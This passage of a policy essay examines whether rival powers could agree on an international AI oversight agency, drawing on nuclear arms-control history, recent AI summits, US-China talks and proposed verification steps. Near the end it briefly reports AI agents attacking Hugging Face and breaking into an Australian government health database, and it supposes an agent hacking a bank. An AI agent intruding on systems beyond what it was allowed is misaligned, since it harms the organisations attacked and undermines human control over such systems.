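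The lead may be worth less than governments think. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would gain little time for safety research. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which supports his argument. But governments act on what they believe about their lead, and the US government says it can keep one.

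### The Baruch Plan and the smaller bargain that followed

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy before the first bomb exploded. American officials developed the idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of early 1946, and Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Hatz takes this sequence from a 2021 history by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. Baruch's main addition was that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

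The two powers disagreed over whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The American sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while its rival still had the only nuclear weapons. Under the Soviet one, the United States would have given up its advantage on trust. A UN commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

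Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a radical scheme can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that the support may be shallow and brief. The number of signatures on an AI appeal may therefore be a poor measure of lasting support.

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes the bargain as the United States sharing nuclear technology with countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The exchange was looser at first, because countries made no general promise to forgo weapons until the NPT in 1968. The IAEA, which grew out of the speech, did not restrict either superpower's weapons. Even so, the Soviet Union opposed strong inspections for several years. It began to support them in the 1960s, partly because it also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, especially West Germany.

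This history is less encouraging for an AI agency than the IAEA's survival suggests. The rivals agreed on inspections of third countries but had to open almost nothing of their own to inspectors. An agency covering frontier AI would need the kind of access that Baruch asked for and failed to get.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, produced the widest agreement so far on the danger. The United States, China and India signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on managing it, but they created no institution. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote, and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use it, which 140 countries supported, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

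The consensus weakened at the Paris summit of February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The two refused for opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text was too vague on global governance and national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against regulation that could kill the industry. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) was mild in any case, and its opening note limited it to civilian uses.

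American opposition then hardened. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in late 2025, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Its delegation objected to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. When the General Assembly voted on the members of its scientific panel in February 2026, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that she also said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. America's allies in Europe and Asia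 voted for the panel.

At the Delhi summit later that month, the US delegation said it rejected global governance of AI. The summit's declaration did little to govern AI. Its 88 endorsers agreed on a shared library of testing tools and other technical resources, which they described as voluntary and non-binding, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

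| Date | Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration on frontier risks | Signed | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on open and ethical AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| February 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel | Against | In favour |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | Signed | Not a signatory |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the UN's role in AI | Objected | In favour |

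China has given up little by supporting UN texts, because none of them provides for inspections of Chinese laboratories. CNews reports that at the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, and said that the opposing view served attempts by some major powers to preserve their superiority through monopoly. He did not offer to open Chinese data centres. China's language is friendlier than that of the United States, which is openly hostile to an agency, but nobody has yet tested whether China would accept one.

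### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other than their UN speeches suggest. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms. The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, but China's statement used "AI".

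Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu gives three possible meanings of "incident": a stolen model, an intrusion by AI, or a market crash. These would need different people on each side, since a finance ministry could handle a market crash but would probably be no use in the first hour of a cyberattack.

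The channel was still not working in mid-November. Officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

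Without the text, "involved" could mean that an officer examines each target or that one approves a list of a thousand. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a much narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts. The Shenzhen promise is far broader but less binding. Trump also declared at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

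None of this required either country to expose anything, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account. A government using a hotline chooses what to say and doesn't have to believe what the other side tells it.

### Rival clubs

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which ten countries promised to protect the supply chains behind AI. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States. They agreed to work together against "economic coercion" and against the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. When asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

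The declaration is the nearest thing so far to the club of chip suppliers that Belfield wanted, but it has large gaps. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the five places he counts on to control the supply chain, have not signed, so it covers neither ASML's machines nor TSMC's factories. It also offers excluded countries no way to qualify for chips by accepting safety rules, so it protects a lead but gives China no reason to accept inspections.

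China has its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home, and China launched it in July 2026. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology, especially with developing countries, and neither aim requires inspectors. The two clubs could still do some of an agency's work by each setting standards for its own members, and those standards might later converge. But they could just as easily produce incompatible tests, with each side dismissing the other's.

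### Middle powers and developing countries

Most of the enthusiasm for common oversight has come from governments outside the two leading powers. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to bring in the companies too, at a meeting on 9 November that ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone among the participants, along with Bessent and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, but no Chinese official.

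The developers who signed promised to disclose known risks, build ways to interrupt a model's operation and let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Everyone agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and collect them in one public place. A common format would make it easier to compare different institutes' findings, which could help an agency later. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

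Two weeks later Macron went further and said that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. That would bring the Paris Call close to Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. It would also give middle powers some leverage, since the European Union can close a large market without American or Chinese approval.

Middle powers do not all want the same thing. Britain, which stayed out of the Paris statement in 2025, took part in the 2026 meeting and plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. Under other proposals, middle powers would build AI themselves. In a 2025 paper endorsed by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), Yoshua Bengio and several European and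 Canadian institutes ask states to pool their computing power, data and talent. A successful joint project would make its members AI developers too, which might leave them less keen on strict inspections.

Developing countries mostly ask for a share of the technology and a say in its rules. In February, Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called for international frameworks that would guarantee their fair inclusion. President Lula of Brazil told the General Assembly in September that a few companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

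The special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November combined these demands with the safety agenda. The framework that António Guterres wants within a year would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and his co-host, said her government should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that a laboratory whose agent hacked a Barbadian bank should pay. She would make the power to disconnect "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A small country could write such a condition into a contract today, but it might struggle to get a large supplier to accept it.

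Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. Guterres hopes for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund for AI in poorer countries, but the summit's final text named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

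The framework would be lighter than "independent oversight" suggests. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it was something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres wanted compatible national approaches rather than a single model, so the overseers might all work for national bodies. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the plan.

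A vote the next day showed how quickly agreement breaks down when a UN text has a controversial sponsor. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, over American and European objections, to approve a Russian draft supporting the UN's scientific panel and its yearly Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. On either count, fewer than half of the participating countries voted for it. The European Union had welcomed the same panel in February, so it presumably objected to the sponsor or to the wording, which included a warning against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, but its approval would give the UN no new power over developers.

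According to Nakanune, another Russian site, India and Qatar were among the countries that voted for it, nine days after the announcement that both had signed the American supply-chain declaration. They evidently see no need to choose a side. An agency could recruit such countries fairly easily if membership gave them chips or expertise, and both camps might accept them as hosts or chairs.

Much will depend on the next secretary-general, who can convene governments but can't commit them to an agreement. Guterres said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. After ten polls, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor.

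### Does division rule out any agency?

On the most pessimistic reading of this record, rivalry blocks every kind of agency with real powers. Washington has said so repeatedly, including in Delhi and at the Security Council. Existing arms control is also in decline. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended inspections under New START, and that other treaties that steadied East-West relations, including those on medium-range missiles, conventional forces and observation flights, had already collapsed or lost members. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, a much narrower problem, have run for years without producing a treaty, and governments have just extended them to 2028.

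The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical. It adds that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because officials want to protect the arms control process. If that is right, an agreement could be worse than none. But hostile states have limited weapons they considered critical when they thought the other side's weapons threatened them more. The Soviet Union, for example, accepted limits on its missiles, including the destruction of a whole class of them under foreign inspection after 1987.

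Officials who reject "global governance" may also be more open to agreement than they seem. They usually use the phrase to mean rules made by the UN, or by a body that gives China a say over American companies. They have not ruled out reciprocal arrangements, and Bessent's presence in Paris suggests some interest in common testing. This is thin evidence that they would accept an inspecting agency, but it weakens the claim that no agreement is possible.

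### A deal between two powers that others join

Another reading is that division rules out a universal agency but allows the United States and China to make a deal and invite others in. The NPT began in much this way. In August 1967, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the treaty, and most of the world eventually joined. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy in September 2026 as moving on separate tracks, with groups of like-minded states, a narrow US-China deal and the UN's universal meetings. Only the US-China track includes both countries whose consent an inspecting agency needs most.

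A shared fear of third parties is the most plausible basis for such a deal. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, and people briefed on the Shenzhen preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse. But an agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals would have to cover open-weight models, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. Beijing would give up part of what makes its AI attractive to developing countries. It would probably ask for chips in return, and Washington already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In one possible bargain, China would delay releasing the most dangerous weights and the United States would sell it more chips. Congress might well object, and more chips would also help China train the next dangerous model.

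Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought that Trump was freer to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. That freedom might disappear if the United States lost its lead.

Other countries might not join an agency if two powers had already set its terms. India refused to sign the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and Lula's complaint about a handful of companies would apply equally to a handful of governments. The draft by Scher and colleagues, with its two-member council, is open to the same objection. Still, a deal between the two powers would cover most frontier development even if other countries resented it. An agency without those two could inspect less than a fifth of the computing power sold since 2022.

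### Could incidents change the calculation?

The third reading is that accidents will change what governments want. Five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's general debate four years ago, and 128 of 194 did in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That month the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of advanced AI, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics. The US-China channel followed two days later.

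The timing suggests a connection, but the United States and China already had reasons to talk, and the United States did not soften its position on global governance. The known victims were companies and governments on friendly terms with the United States, so an incident between rivals would be a harder test. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking if American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, or Chinese agents into American infrastructure.

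The Cuban missile crisis could have killed hundreds of millions of people, but it led to only limited agreements between the superpowers. It ended in October 1962, and by the following June they had agreed on a hotline. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States had asked for seven a year and the Soviet Union had offered three. Intrusive inspections of missile bases didn't begin for another quarter of a century. A serious AI incident might likewise lead rival powers to set up a working channel of communication or ban something they could monitor from outside, but still not to accept inspectors.

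Political changes at home may matter as much as shocks from abroad. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to agree. Rivals who had relied on informal understandings may turn them into a written agreement with little monitoring. Those who had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive inspections. If she is right, an unwritten promise like the one made in Shenzhen could become a lightly monitored agreement when the United States changes president, which is due to happen in January 2029.

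The evidence so far best supports the second reading, but only for modest agreements. The two powers can set up a channel and compare methods, because neither step exposes much. As the pessimists say, neither government has shown any willingness to admit foreign inspectors. An incident could change that, but nobody can say how bad it would have to be.

### What would count as real movement

Each step below would suggest that rival powers might agree to an agency, because it would either require a government to give something up or create a practice that an agency could use. More signatures on voluntary appeals would be weak evidence, since the two countries that matter most can ignore such appeals. The steps are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

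| Step | What it would require | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A written definition of an AI incident | Agreement on what each side must report | None published |
| A timed drill on the US-China channel | Named officials on call at both ends | Channel not yet working in mid-November |
| Both countries' experts test the same model | Shared tasks and scoring | Exchange of methods discussed |
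| Exchange of lists of large data centres | Some exposure of capacity and location | No known offer |
| A visit to one civilian data centre in each country | Foreign inspectors on site | No known offer |

Joint testing could start with a model whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3. The American and British institutes have tested it, and a Chinese institute could run the same tasks without either side revealing a secret model. If they could not manage even this, it would be a poor sign for an agency.

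The first inspection visit could be an experiment. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on underground tests. The two governments had signed that limit in 1974 but ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on how to verify it. For AI, inspectors could visit two data centres that do no military work, where they would count the chips and try out power meters while the operator ran a training job agreed by both sides. The operators would learn what the instruments revealed, and each government could then judge the risk to its secrets from experience.
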